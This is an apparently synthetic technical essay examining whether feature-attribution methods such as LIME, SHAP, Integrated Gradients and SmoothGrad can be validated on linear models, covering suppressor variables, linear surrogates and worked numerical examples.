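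Passing the recovery test did not predict which methods would do better on the network. The team altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, with a smaller change indicating a better ranking. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when the features were altered with random noise, while the five methods that fail the recovery test did best when the features were set to zero. The results were similar for the highest-ranked features, for other networks, and for a second dataset on home-equity loans. In each case, the methods that did best were those whose own perturbations resembled the ones in the evaluation. This fits a theorem in the same paper that no explanation simpler than the model it explains can be accurate in every neighbourhood of the input.

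Han and colleagues still recommend methods that pass the recovery test. For continuous data, these are the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, and the modified versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. They consider LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion unreliable for such data, even when modified. This is good advice for someone who wants to know the effect of small changes to the inputs, but on this evidence, a method that fails the test would be better for predicting what the network would output without a certain feature.

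### Methods that agree on linear models and disagree elsewhere

The argument against relying on linear tests is that passing them is not enough. It also has three premises:

1. Several methods give identical explanations of every linear model.
2. These methods give conflicting explanations of some nonlinear models.
3. Conflicting explanations of the same prediction cannot all be correct.

It follows that a method can be right about every linear model and wrong about others.

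Ancona and colleagues prove the first premise for five methods: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, ε-LRP, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at a reference input. With a reference of zero, all five return wᵢxᵢ on a linear model. ε-LRP and DeepLIFT are gradient times input with a modified slope at each nonlinear unit, so they reduce to gradient times input on a linear model, which has no such units. Occlusion subtracts the output without feature i from the output with it, which leaves wᵢxᵢ. SHAP also returns wᵢxᵢ if it sets absent features to zero.

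For the second premise, a single product is enough. The gradient of x1x2 is (x2, x1). At the input (1, 1) this equals (1, 1), and multiplying by the input leaves it unchanged. Integrated Gradients instead follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the gradient grows steadily from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Its average is (0.5, 0.5), which is therefore the attribution. Occlusion agrees with gradient times input, since removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. SHAP agrees with Integrated Gradients, because whichever feature arrives second adds the whole 1, and each feature arrives second in half of the orders. If we square x1, all four methods give different answers:

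| Method, at (1, 1) with reference (0, 0) | 3x1 − 2x2 | x1x2 | x1²x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3, −2 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Occlusion | 3, −2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| SHAP | 3, −2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

The choice between the methods matters only in the last two columns, so the first column cannot help anyone make it. On x1x2, the answers differ by a factor of two. On h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2, at the input (0.75, 1), gradient times input gives x2 an attribution of 1, while Integrated Gradients gives it −0.5. The signs differ, so whether x2 appears to have raised or lowered the prediction depends on the method.

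Some pairs of methods agree on nonlinear models as well as linear ones, so a linear test doesn't need to distinguish between them. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove that SmoothGrad and C-LIME converge to the same explanation as the number of samples grows, and the result is not limited to linear models. Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP equals gradient times input on any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs.

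There are also networks on which all the methods agree. Ancona and colleagues trained two networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. One had a single hidden layer, and the other was an LSTM, a type of network that reads the words in order and multiplies some internal quantities together. For each review, they removed 100 random sets of words and compared the change in output with the sum of the attributions for those words. On the shallow network, all the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlation was close to its maximum for sets of almost any size. Each word contributed nearly independently of the others, so the guarantee for linear models carried over. On the LSTM, the methods differed, and the attributions from DeepLIFT did not even add up to the change in output. Removing words showed that a linear guarantee was relevant only to the shallow network, which could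 not be inferred from accuracy because both networks classified 87.3% of test reviews correctly.

The third premise is the weakest. Ancona and colleagues define a property called sensitivity-n, which holds if the attributions for any n features add up to the change in output when we remove those n features. At (1, 1), removing x1, x2 or both from x1x2 lowers the output by 1. The attribution (1, 1) matches the effect of removing either feature alone, and (0.5, 0.5) matches the effect of removing both, but no pair of numbers matches all three removals. The two attributions conflict only if we take them to describe the same removals.

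Ancona and colleagues conclude that the methods can satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model contains an interaction. The model 3x1 − 2x2² is nonlinear but has no interaction, and occlusion gives the right total for every set of its features. For occlusion, then, the model only has to be additive.

The same difference appeared in a network that recognised handwritten digits. Ancona and colleagues removed pixels one at a time, starting with those that each method ranked highest. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order given by Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. They interpret this as evidence that occlusion better captures the effects of individual features, and Integrated Gradients the effects of features acting together.

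If we accept that the methods compute different quantities, the argument supports only the weaker conclusion that passing the linear test does not show which quantity a method computes on a nonlinear model. On a linear model, the effect of removing a feature equals the feature's fair share of the output, so the test cannot show which of the two a method computes. This is still a serious limitation, because users who see an attribution of 0.5 need to know what it measures.

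Passing the test is only weak evidence that a method is reliable if most unreliable methods pass too. Suppose that every reliable method passes, that 80% of unreliable ones also pass, and that we start out giving a method a 50% chance of being reliable. Passing raises that probability to only 56%, whereas failing lowers it to zero. The 80% is invented, but the true figure may well be high, because designers know the right answer for linear models in advance. Taimeskhanov and Garreau, for example, could choose the weights in their recipe to produce it.

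Results about linear models can still be treated as evidence that a method works more generally. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), which examines explanations of deep networks, introduces LIME by saying that it approximates the coefficients of a linear model with high probability. This overstates LIME's accuracy even for linear models, where it multiplies each coefficient by a different factor. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that Integrated Gradients and SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring the behaviour of richer models, although both handle linear models correctly.

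### Does failing the test disqualify a method?

One of Garreau and von Luxburg's two reasons for studying LIME on linear models is that LIME gives most weight to samples near the input, so the model only has to be roughly linear there. When they tested a nonlinear model of Boston house prices, LIME's coefficients roughly matched what their linear theory predicted from the model's slopes at the input. However, the neighbourhood can't be arbitrarily small. If only the closest samples count, they all fall in the same bins as the input, so the binary features that record this all equal 1 and the surrogate is a constant.

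The other reason is that LIME already has faults on linear models, such as giving very unequal coefficients to features with equal weights. They write, "Our guess is that such behavior will only worsen for more complicated f".

Part of this guess follows from how LIME works. Without its usual penalty on large coefficients, LIME is a weighted regression, so its explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each. If we add an interaction to f(x) = 3x1 − 2x2, the new explanation is the distorted explanation of f plus the explanation of the interaction. Whether the total distortion grows depends on the interaction. The table shows the coefficients LIME would give with unlimited samples, for the input (2, 1), data centred on (1, 1) with a standard deviation of 1, and a bandwidth of 1. The last column shows the factor by which LIME overstates the size of x1's slope relative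 to that of x2.

| Model | True slopes at (2, 1) | LIME's coefficients | Overstatement of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x1 − 2x2 | 3, −2 | 3.41, −0.93 | 2.4 |
| 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 | 7, 6 | 7.96, 1.87 | 3.7 |
| 3x1 − 2x2 + 0.5x1x2 | 3.5, −1 | 3.98, −0.58 | 2.0 |

The large interaction makes the fault worse, as Garreau and von Luxburg guessed, but the small one reduces it. The weighted samples are centred on x1 = 1.5, between the average of the data and the input, so LIME measures the slope of x2 there instead of at x1 = 2. With the large interaction, this gives a slope of 4 instead of 6, which adds to LIME's understatement of x2. With the small one, it gives −1.25 instead of −1, which offsets part of the understatement. So a fault on linear models carries over to more complex ones, but it doesn't necessarily get worse.

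On VGG-16, a deep network that classifies photographs, Kindermans and colleagues found that two methods that fail their linear example with y and ε beat one that solves it. For each way of estimating the signal, they ranked the patches of an image by importance, replaced each in turn with its average colour, and measured how quickly the network's confidence fell. The simple pattern, which solves the example, did worse than taking the weights as the signal, as DeconvNet and Guided BackProp implicitly do, and worse than taking the whole input as the signal, as LRP does. The refined version, with separate patterns for positive and negative sums, did best.

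Images with blanked-out patches look unlike anything in the network's training data, so a fall in confidence is an imperfect measure of how good an explanation is. Even so, the result is evidence against using a linear test to rank methods for deep networks. It is more favorable to using linear models to design methods, since the winning method came from an analysis of linear models, but that method won only after Kindermans and colleagues had adapted it to the ReLU.

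Failure to recover a linear model's coefficients does not count against a method that isn't meant to describe linear effects. The mixed partial derivative ∂²/∂x1∂x2, for example, measures the interaction between two features. It is 0 for f and 4 for h. It recovers none of f's coefficients, which is correct because f has no interaction. Failure is much more serious for a method that is meant to return a feature's slope near the input but returns the wrong slope for f. The greater complexity of real networks does not excuse this error, because a network built from ReLU units is exactly linear in a small region around almost every input, and the method's task there is the same as it was for f.

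## Are the true coefficients the right thing to recover?

A linear model's coefficients describe it completely, but they can mislead someone who wants to know which features are related to the target. Kindermans and colleagues' example of a signal and a distractor illustrates this problem. Neuroscientists had encountered it earlier, when they used linear classifiers to find where in the brain a process takes place.

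### A feature that only cancels noise

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe one channel that records brain activity mixed with a heartbeat, and another that records only the heartbeat. Let z be the activity, which is 1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other, and let n be the heartbeat:

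x1 = z + n and x2 = n.

As in Kindermans and colleagues' example, the best linear model is x1 − x2, so an explanation that recovers its coefficients ranks x2 as high as x1. Anyone who read the coefficients as a map of brain activity would place half of that activity in x2, a channel that records only the heart.

Suppose the two conditions are equally common and n is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then the sign of x1 identifies the condition in 84% of cases, the sign of x2 in 50%, and the sign of x1 − x2 in all of them. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable, meaning that it has no statistical relation to the target but improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature.

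A suppressor can even have the largest coefficient. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, x2 has the same average in both conditions, but its noise is correlated with the noise in x1. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the coefficient of x1. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for x1 alone, 0.04 for x2 alone, and 0.92 for the classifier's output.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A blood marker indicates a disease that is equally common in both sexes, but the marker's normal level differs between them. A model can use the patient's sex to adjust for this difference. A clinician who sees that sex has a large coefficient may wrongly conclude that it is a risk factor.

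### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe and colleagues distinguish between backward models, which compute the target from the measurements, and forward models, which describe how the target shows up in the measurements. The model x1 − x2 is a backward model. In the matching forward model, x1 is 1 × z plus noise and x2 is 0 × z plus noise. The numbers 1 and 0 form the pattern, an idea that Kindermans and colleagues later built into PatternNet.

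Haufe and colleagues prove that every linear backward model has exactly one matching forward model, provided that the noise is uncorrelated with the backward model's output. For a single output, the forward model's pattern is each feature's covariance with the output divided by the output's variance, which is the pattern PatternNet uses. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the pattern is proportional to the backward model's coefficients, so the coefficients can be interpreted directly. Brain recordings rarely meet this condition. Neuroscientists still convert coefficients to patterns. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does so for magnetic recordings because the raw coefficients also cancel noise.

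But the pattern doesn't describe the model any better. A cruder model that predicts z from x1 alone has the pattern (1, 0.5), because its output still contains n, which x2 measures. The pattern therefore assigns a nonzero value to x2, which the model doesn't use and which has no relation to the target. It gives x2 the expected zero only if the model has removed the noise.

### Which methods credit a suppressor?

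Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature can count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. They tested explanation methods against this rule on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The label affected blobs in the upper left and lower left corners. A random distractor, unrelated to the label, affected the upper left and upper right corners, and all the pixels contained correlated noise. They trained logistic regressions on 100 such datasets. The models were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

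The main score measured how well an explanation ranked the label-related pixels above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. LIME scored about 0.6, as did permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values between cases and measures how much accuracy drops. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. The pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1. Permutation importance and LRP gave more importance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contained only the signal.

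This test favours methods that use the pattern. On these data, the covariance between each pixel and the label would also score very well, and it can be computed without a model. The maps that PatternNet and PatternAttribution produced for single images barely resembled those images and closely matched the average map for the whole dataset. A high score shows that a method finds label-related pixels, but not that it explains what a model did with them.

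Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the results algebraically for a problem with two features. The noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and a correlation of c. The coefficients of the best linear classifier are in the ratio

1 : −c × s1/s2,

so the suppressor's coefficient is non-zero whenever the noise is correlated, and its relative size has no upper limit. They show that gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, permutation importance and counterfactual explanations all involve the suppressor. The pattern and PatternAttribution give it zero. (Their formula for Integrated Gradients contains squared features, which cannot be right for a linear model, but the correct formula also gives a non-zero value.)

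The table shows the results of applying several of these methods to the model x1 − x2 when z = 1 and n = −2. The input is then (−1, −2) and the output is 1.

| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0); SHAP ignoring correlations | −1 | 2 |
| SHAP respecting correlations | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Permutation importance (rise in mean squared error) | 4 | 2 |
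| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

The noise in this case is larger than the signal, so x1 alone points to the wrong condition. Someone who knows only x1 would expect z to be −0.76 on average, and then learning x2 raises this to 1. Learning x2 before x1 doesn't change the expected value of z. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlations averages these two changes, 1.76 and 0, and gives x2 most of the credit.

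Faithfulness tests that delete features also give higher scores to explanations that assign importance to x2, because deleting x2 lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 84%. Wilming and colleagues conclude that these tests, which many researchers treat as a gold standard, are a poor substitute for a definition of correctness.

### In defence of the coefficients

The coefficient of −1 for x2 does describe the model correctly. If x2 rises by one while x1 stays fixed, the output falls by one. If the channel that records x2 breaks, the predictions get worse. An engineer who removed x2 because an explanation gave it zero would lower the model's accuracy by 16 percentage points.

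The coefficient also describes a real conditional relationship in the data. Among cases with the same x1, a higher x2 means that more of x1 is noise, so z must be lower. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats suppression as a form of collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, and holding it fixed creates an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated. Here x1 is the collider, because z and n both cause it. A rule that examines one feature at a time misses this association.

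Critics can answer that nobody holds x1 fixed in reality. When the heart beats harder, x1 and x2 rise together and the model's output stays the same. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to question whether a model "uses" a suppressor at all when the model's output is statistically independent of it. In their hiring example, a model might give a coefficient to a protected attribute such as sex because this corrects for the attribute's distortion of another feature, such as a test score. A regulator who saw only the coefficient could mistake this correction for discrimination.

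The coefficient is the effect of editing x2 in the model's input and leaving x1 alone, while the zero is the effect of changing the heartbeat itself, which alters both features. Editing the input can also produce impossible cases. For example, x1 = 5 with x2 = −5 would require z to be 10, but z is always 1 or −1.

Chen and colleagues used their loan and gene examples to argue that the choice between explaining the model and explaining the data depends on the application. They also trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The version of SHAP that ignores correlations gave no credit to body mass index, which was not an input, but the version that accounts for correlations did, because body mass index is correlated with the inputs. This credit is misleading as an account of the model, but it could help to reveal that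 a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its designers left out. Chen and colleagues consider the model the right thing to explain in most applications.

They also found that biologists can get closer to the data by changing the model instead of the explanation. A lasso regression tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated genes, whereas an elastic net spreads the coefficients over the group. When both models were explained with the version of SHAP that ignores correlations, more of the true genes were found with the elastic net than with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the version of SHAP that respects correlations required six hours of preparatory computation.

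"True to the data" is ambiguous. The version of SHAP that Chen and colleagues call true to the data gives the suppressor 0.88 in the table, while the rule of statistical association requires zero. They differ because SHAP measures what a feature adds to the others, while the rule applies to each feature alone.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* takes a stricter position than Chen and colleagues. It argues that methods that assign importance to suppressors cannot reliably be used to check models, make scientific discoveries or choose interventions, because all of these require knowing which features are related to the target. This argument is convincing for scientific discovery but too strong for checking models. The same paper mentions a developer who wants to find and remove unused features, and that developer needs the coefficients. A rejected loan applicant can also use the coefficients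 to change the bank's decision, though not necessarily to become less likely to default.

### From linear to nonlinear images

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to nonlinear problems. It used generated images of 64 × 64 pixels in which a T-shape and an L-shape, each made of four blocks, determine the class. An explanation should highlight only the pixels of the shapes.

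| Task | How the classes differ |
|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left, or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes in the same places, but multiplied with the background |
| Moving | A T or an L in a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each added or subtracted; the class depends on whether the signs match |

The backgrounds were white noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so pixels outside a shape can act as suppressors for those inside it. The team trained a logistic regression for the linear task, and a fully connected network and a convolutional network for all four tasks. It included only models with a test accuracy of about 80% or more. It then compared 16 explanation methods with four baselines that ignore the model, including the Laplace filter, which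 detects edges.

They used three scores. Precision is the share of the shape's pixels that rank at the top of an explanation. Importance mass accuracy is the share of the total importance that falls on the shape. The earth mover's distance measures how far the importance would have to move to match the shape, and they rescaled it so that 1 is perfect.

On the linear task, the explanations scored about the same for all three models in most cases. On the nonlinear tasks, the scores varied more and depended on the model. With moving shapes on smoothed noise, the fully connected network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional one 100%, yet explanations of the convolutional network scored much better. Success on suppressors in the linear case also did not reliably carry over to the nonlinear tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear task but were weaker on most of the nonlinear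 ones, although they were the best methods on XOR.

Most methods scored lower with smoothed noise than with white noise, as the theory of suppressors predicts. On the moving and XOR tasks with smoothed noise, the Laplace filter, an edge detector, beat nearly all the explanation methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods because the shapes had much sharper edges than the background.

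The linear and nonlinear tasks also differ in how visible the shapes are. Clark and colleagues adjusted the strength of the shapes separately for each task to reach the required accuracy. On the white and smoothed backgrounds, the shape's weight in the mix was only 0.02 to 0.03 for the linear task, but 0.375 to 0.575 for the task with moving shapes. Differences in scores between the tasks therefore reflect the visibility of the shapes as well as the nonlinearity.

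The rule of statistical association also has a weakness on the XOR task. Any single pixel of a shape is as likely to be raised as lowered in both classes, so no pixel is associated with the class on its own, and every pixel would be unimportant under the rule. Clark and colleagues state that their correct answer agrees with the rule on this task, but they can count the shapes as important only because they also accept features that determine the class by construction.

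In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether removing the correlations between features fixes the explanations. Whitening replaces the features with uncorrelated mixtures, each of which still corresponds to one original feature. They trained models on whitened versions of smaller XAI-TRIS images with smoothed backgrounds. Three of the five whitening techniques brought the average scores nearly back to the level for white-noise backgrounds, but the improvement varied between explanation methods and between models.

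Whitening does not fully remove the problem even for x1 − x2. Sphering, a whitening technique, changes the coefficients from 1 and −1 to 0.89 and −0.45, so the suppressor's coefficient is half the size of the other. The whitened version of x2 equals (2n − z)/√5. Because it contains some of z, giving it importance no longer breaks the rule, but a user who attributes that importance to the original x2 will still be misled.

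### A close imitation that predicts badly

Surrogate models add another step between the explanation and the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, asks whether a linear surrogate that closely imitates a network also captures what makes the network accurate. The paper defines a network's linearity score as

1 − (mean squared difference between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs),

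where the surrogate is the linear model that best fits those outputs. A score of 1 means that the network behaves linearly on the data. For a network trained on x sin(x) between −4 and 4, the score was about zero. This is the expected result, because the function is symmetric and the best-fitting line is flat.

On data about medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Eshbaugh also measured how much of the variance in the actual costs each model explained:

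| Model | Variance in costs explained |
|---|---|
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

No linear surrogate could capture the network's advantage over the best linear model. That advantage is nine percentage points, about as large as the 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate misses. The surrogate can therefore have a score as high as 0.92 and still leave out everything that justified using a network.

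The surrogate also did worse than the linear model fitted directly to the costs, which is more surprising. If both are least-squares fits on the same data, the gap of 0.11 between them is the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error is only 0.13, so this correction would raise its explained variance from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network should not be this easy to improve, so the gap probably comes partly from how Eshbaugh fitted or evaluated the surrogate.

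An experiment on Californian house prices gives better evidence that how closely a surrogate imitates a network need not indicate how accurate the surrogate is. Eshbaugh trained a network on the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score, which measures this imitation, was about 0.65 both within that range and for the top 10% of incomes. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's within the range, but 0.086 smaller for the top 10%. Nobody could therefore have learned from the score which of the two to trust for the highest incomes.

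## What do an explanation's coefficients mean when the model is not linear?

A linear surrogate has coefficients whatever model it approximates. If the model is linear and the surrogate uses the same features, the surrogate's coefficients are the model's own. Otherwise, they describe the straight line (or flat surface, with several features) that best fits the model, and that line depends on the inputs at which we compare the surrogate with the model.

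### The best linear approximation

Suppose we draw inputs X from some distribution, run a model m on each, and fit a linear function to the outputs by least squares. With unlimited samples, the fitted coefficients are

β = E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ E[X m(X)],

where X is a column of feature values with a 1 on top for the constant, and E is the average over the distribution. The slopes, meaning all the coefficients except the constant, equal Σ⁻¹ cov(X, m(X)). Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and cov(X, m(X)) lists each feature's covariance with the output. For a single feature, the slope is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input.

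In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) study this formula for ordinary regression on observed data. The formula requires finite variances and no redundant features, but the relationship doesn't have to be linear. A deep network therefore has a best linear approximation, just as 3x1 − 2x2 does. However, Buja and colleagues prove that the slopes depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the function is nonlinear.

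If a function is a straight line, the best linear fit is that line, wherever we sample it. Conversely, if a function of one feature has the same fitted slope wherever we sample it, the function is a straight line. When we sample only two inputs, the fitted line passes through both points, so its slope is the slope between them. That slope must then be the same for every pair of inputs, which is true only of a straight line.

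Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016), in *Models as Approximations — Part II*, call a slope well specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs. A slope that does depend on it is a compromise between the function's slopes at different inputs. They point out that two studies of the same relationship can therefore report different slopes without either being wrong, if their data cover different ranges. Similarly, two explanation tools that perturb an input differently can return different coefficients for the same nonlinear model, even with unlimited samples and no bugs.

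### The slope of x³ at zero

The derivative of x³ is 3x², which is 0 at x = 0, so a gradient explanation at zero gives the feature no weight. But if the inputs X are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s², a line fitted to their cubes has slope 3s². This is the covariance of X and X³, which is E[X⁴] = 3s⁴, divided by the variance.

This slope is also the average of the derivative 3x² over the same inputs. The match is an instance of Stein's identity, which says that for a normally distributed X with variance s²,

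cov(X, m(X)) = s² E[m′(X)].

The proof is an integration by parts. If μ is the mean, the normal density φ satisfies φ′(x) = −(x − μ)φ(x)/s². Therefore

cov(X, m(X)) = ∫ (x − μ) m(x) φ(x) dx = −s² ∫ m(x) φ′(x) dx = s² ∫ m′(x) φ(x) dx.

Dividing by s² shows that the regression slope under normal sampling equals the average gradient.

Both 0 and 3s² are correct coefficients for x³ at zero. The gradient, 0, describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, while 3s² describes the average effect per unit over changes of around s. The 0 could badly mislead a user who wants to know whether the feature matters, since the output rises from −8 to 8 as x goes from −2 to 2.

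Stein's identity depends on the inputs being normally distributed. The table compares three distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Distribution of the inputs | Average gradient of x³ | Fitted slope |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 | 3 | 1.8 |
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 3 | 1 |

The average gradient is the same in all three rows, but the fitted slope varies by a factor of three. The width of a neighbourhood alone therefore does not determine the coefficient.

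### Why SmoothGrad and C-LIME agree

SmoothGrad averages gradients over normally distributed copies of the input, and C-LIME fits a linear function to the outputs on such copies. With several features, Stein's identity becomes

Σ⁻¹ cov(X, m(X)) = E[∇m(X)],

where ∇m is the gradient. The left side is what C-LIME returns with unlimited samples, and the right side is what SmoothGrad returns. This is how Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two methods agree in expectation.

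The theorem is stated for any function, but its proof uses integration by parts, which fails if the function jumps. For example, a function that is 0 below zero and 1 above it has a gradient of 0 on both sides, so SmoothGrad returns 0, while C-LIME, centred on the jump, returns about 0.4/s. The theorem therefore covers ReLU networks, whose outputs have kinks but no jumps, but not decision trees.

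Where the theorem applies, C-LIME's coefficients are average gradients around the input. For a single-index model, which applies a curve to one weighted sum of the features, these averages are proportional to the weights unless they are zero. For the interaction model h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2, with normal noise that is independent across features, the coefficients are 7 and 6 around (2, 1) and 7 and 2 around (1, 1). They depend on the centre of the neighbourhood but not on its width, because the gradient of h changes at a constant rate and the changes in opposite directions cancel.

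Agarwal and colleagues tested the theorem on small neural networks trained on simulated data and on data about company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two methods' explanations nearly matched with as few as 100 perturbed copies, and SmoothGrad's stabilized faster than C-LIME's. For x³ at zero, with s = 1 and 100 copies, both methods also give the same average, 3, but the typical error is about 0.42 for SmoothGrad and 0.65 for C-LIME.

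The model always returns the same output for the same input, so these errors don't come from noise in the outputs. Buja and colleagues show that nonlinearity and random inputs are enough to make fitted slopes vary between samples. If the model were linear, C-LIME would return its exact coefficients every time, as long as it had at least one more copy than there are features. So if C-LIME's coefficients change from run to run, that is evidence that the model is not linear over the region sampled.

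### A fit in one neighbourhood fails in another

Han and colleagues prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. They define the distance between a model and a class of simple surrogates as the largest error, anywhere in the input space, that the best surrogate in the class makes:

d(m, G) = min over g in G of (max over x of the error of g at x).

The theorem says that if a surrogate fits the model in one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood of that input where its largest error is at least d(m, G). The proof has three steps:

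1. Find the input x* where the surrogate's error is largest.
2. The error at x* is at least d(m, G), because no surrogate in the class has a smaller largest error than that.
3. Take the straight line from the input being explained to x* as the new neighbourhood. It contains x*, so the surrogate's largest error there is at least d(m, G).

For x³ with inputs between −2 and 2, the best line is 3x. It is off by 2 at −2, −1, 1 and 2, so the distance, measured by the largest absolute error, is 2. The gradient explanation at zero is a flat line, which is nearly exact close to zero but off by 8 at x = 2. C-LIME with s = 0.1 gives a slope of 0.03, which is still off by 7.94 at x = 2.

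The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Its proof never uses the surrogate's good fit in the first neighbourhood, and the second neighbourhood may stretch across the whole input space to an input that would never occur in practice. The theorem shows that a line cannot match a curve everywhere, but not that an explanation that fits one neighbourhood of practical interest will fail in another. Han and colleagues reasonably conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile without first specifying a neighbourhood. For a linear model the distance is 0, so one explanation can be right in every neighbourhood.

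### What tabular LIME computes

The usual version of LIME for tabular data regresses the model's outputs on indicators for the input's bins, so its coefficients are not average gradients. In their second paper on this version, Garreau and von Luxburg derive a formula for any model with bounded outputs. With unlimited samples, the coefficient of feature j is

βj = c⁻ᵈ × (p²c² E[π zj m(x)] − pc E[π m(x)]) / (pc − 1), where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) exp(−1/(2ν²)).

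Here d is the number of features, p the number of bins per feature and ν the bandwidth. The averages run over LIME's altered inputs x, each with a weight π, and zj is 1 if x falls in the same bin as the original input for feature j and 0 otherwise. The formula looks forbidding, but it simplifies to

βj = (weighted average output inside the input's bin for feature j) − (weighted average output outside it).

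It is the same comparison that LIME makes on linear models, with the model's output in place of the feature's value.

The formula assumes that LIME applies no penalty to large coefficients and that the input lies within the range of the training data. The theorem's guarantee requires more than 10^16 samples for ten features, but in experiments LIME's coefficients closely matched the formula at the default of 5,000. The formula implies that a feature the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, even if the model is highly nonlinear in the other features.

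Suppose the model is x³, the data and LIME's samples follow a standard normal distribution, and LIME divides x into four equally likely bins. The top bin starts at about 0.67. The average cube is 3.12 inside it and −1.04 outside it, so LIME returns a coefficient of 4.16 for every input in the bin. The true slope is 1.47 at x = 0.7 and 27 at x = 3.

Decision trees produce stranger results. A tree splits the input space into boxes and returns a constant in each one. LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations, so Garreau and von Luxburg work out the coefficients for one box and then add up the boxes. Consider two features with four bins each, which makes 16 cells, and a model that returns 1 in one cell and 0 in the other 15. At the default bandwidth, LIME gives these coefficients:

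| Position of the input | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the special cell | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Same bin for x1, different bin for x2 | 0.23 | −0.11 |
| Different bins for both | −0.08 | −0.08 |

The coefficient of 0.23 in the middle row is an artefact, since the output is 0 for every value of x1 as long as x2 stays in its current bin. LIME gives x1 this coefficient because its samples also vary x2, and only samples that share the input's bin for x1 can land in the special cell. The coefficient is the same whether the input is one bin away from that cell or three, because LIME's weights depend only on how many features have left their bins.

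Garreau and von Luxburg found this effect in a real tree fitted to a function with a single bump. For two inputs far from the bump but in line with it, LIME gave a high coefficient to the feature they shared with the bump. They expect such artefacts to be less visible with many features, because fewer inputs line up, and suggest that weights based on more than bin counts might help. However, weighting by ordinary distance can make a coefficient vanish at certain bandwidths.

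### How wide should the neighbourhood be?

A linear surrogate is usually more accurate in a narrow neighbourhood, but it then describes only small changes in the input. The table shows C-LIME's results for x³ around x = 1, where the gradient is 3.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Slope | Share of the output's variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 3 | Close to 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 0.98 |
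| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.60 |

This is the usual pattern. Buja and colleagues observe that a linear approximation is more likely to look correct over a narrow range. Around x = 0, though, the line explains 60% of the variance however wide the neighbourhood is, because x³ has the same shape at every scale. Narrowing the neighbourhood shrinks the errors and the variation in the output in the same proportion.

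Agarwal and colleagues found that both C-LIME and SmoothGrad needed fewer samples to stabilize when the noise was narrower. Their theory predicts the opposite for very narrow noise, and they attribute this mismatch to the theory's worst-case bounds. Buja and colleagues' result suggests that narrow noise helps because the model is closer to linear over a narrow range, so the slopes vary less.

The advantage of a wide neighbourhood is that nearby inputs get similar explanations. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the model's gradient is never longer than M, moving the input by one unit changes the expected explanation by at most M/(2s). For example, the gradient of a single ReLU unit, max(0, x), jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0. SmoothGrad with s = 1 changes much more gradually, from 0.46 at x = −0.1 to 0.54 at x = 0.1, but neither value is close to the actual slope at its input.

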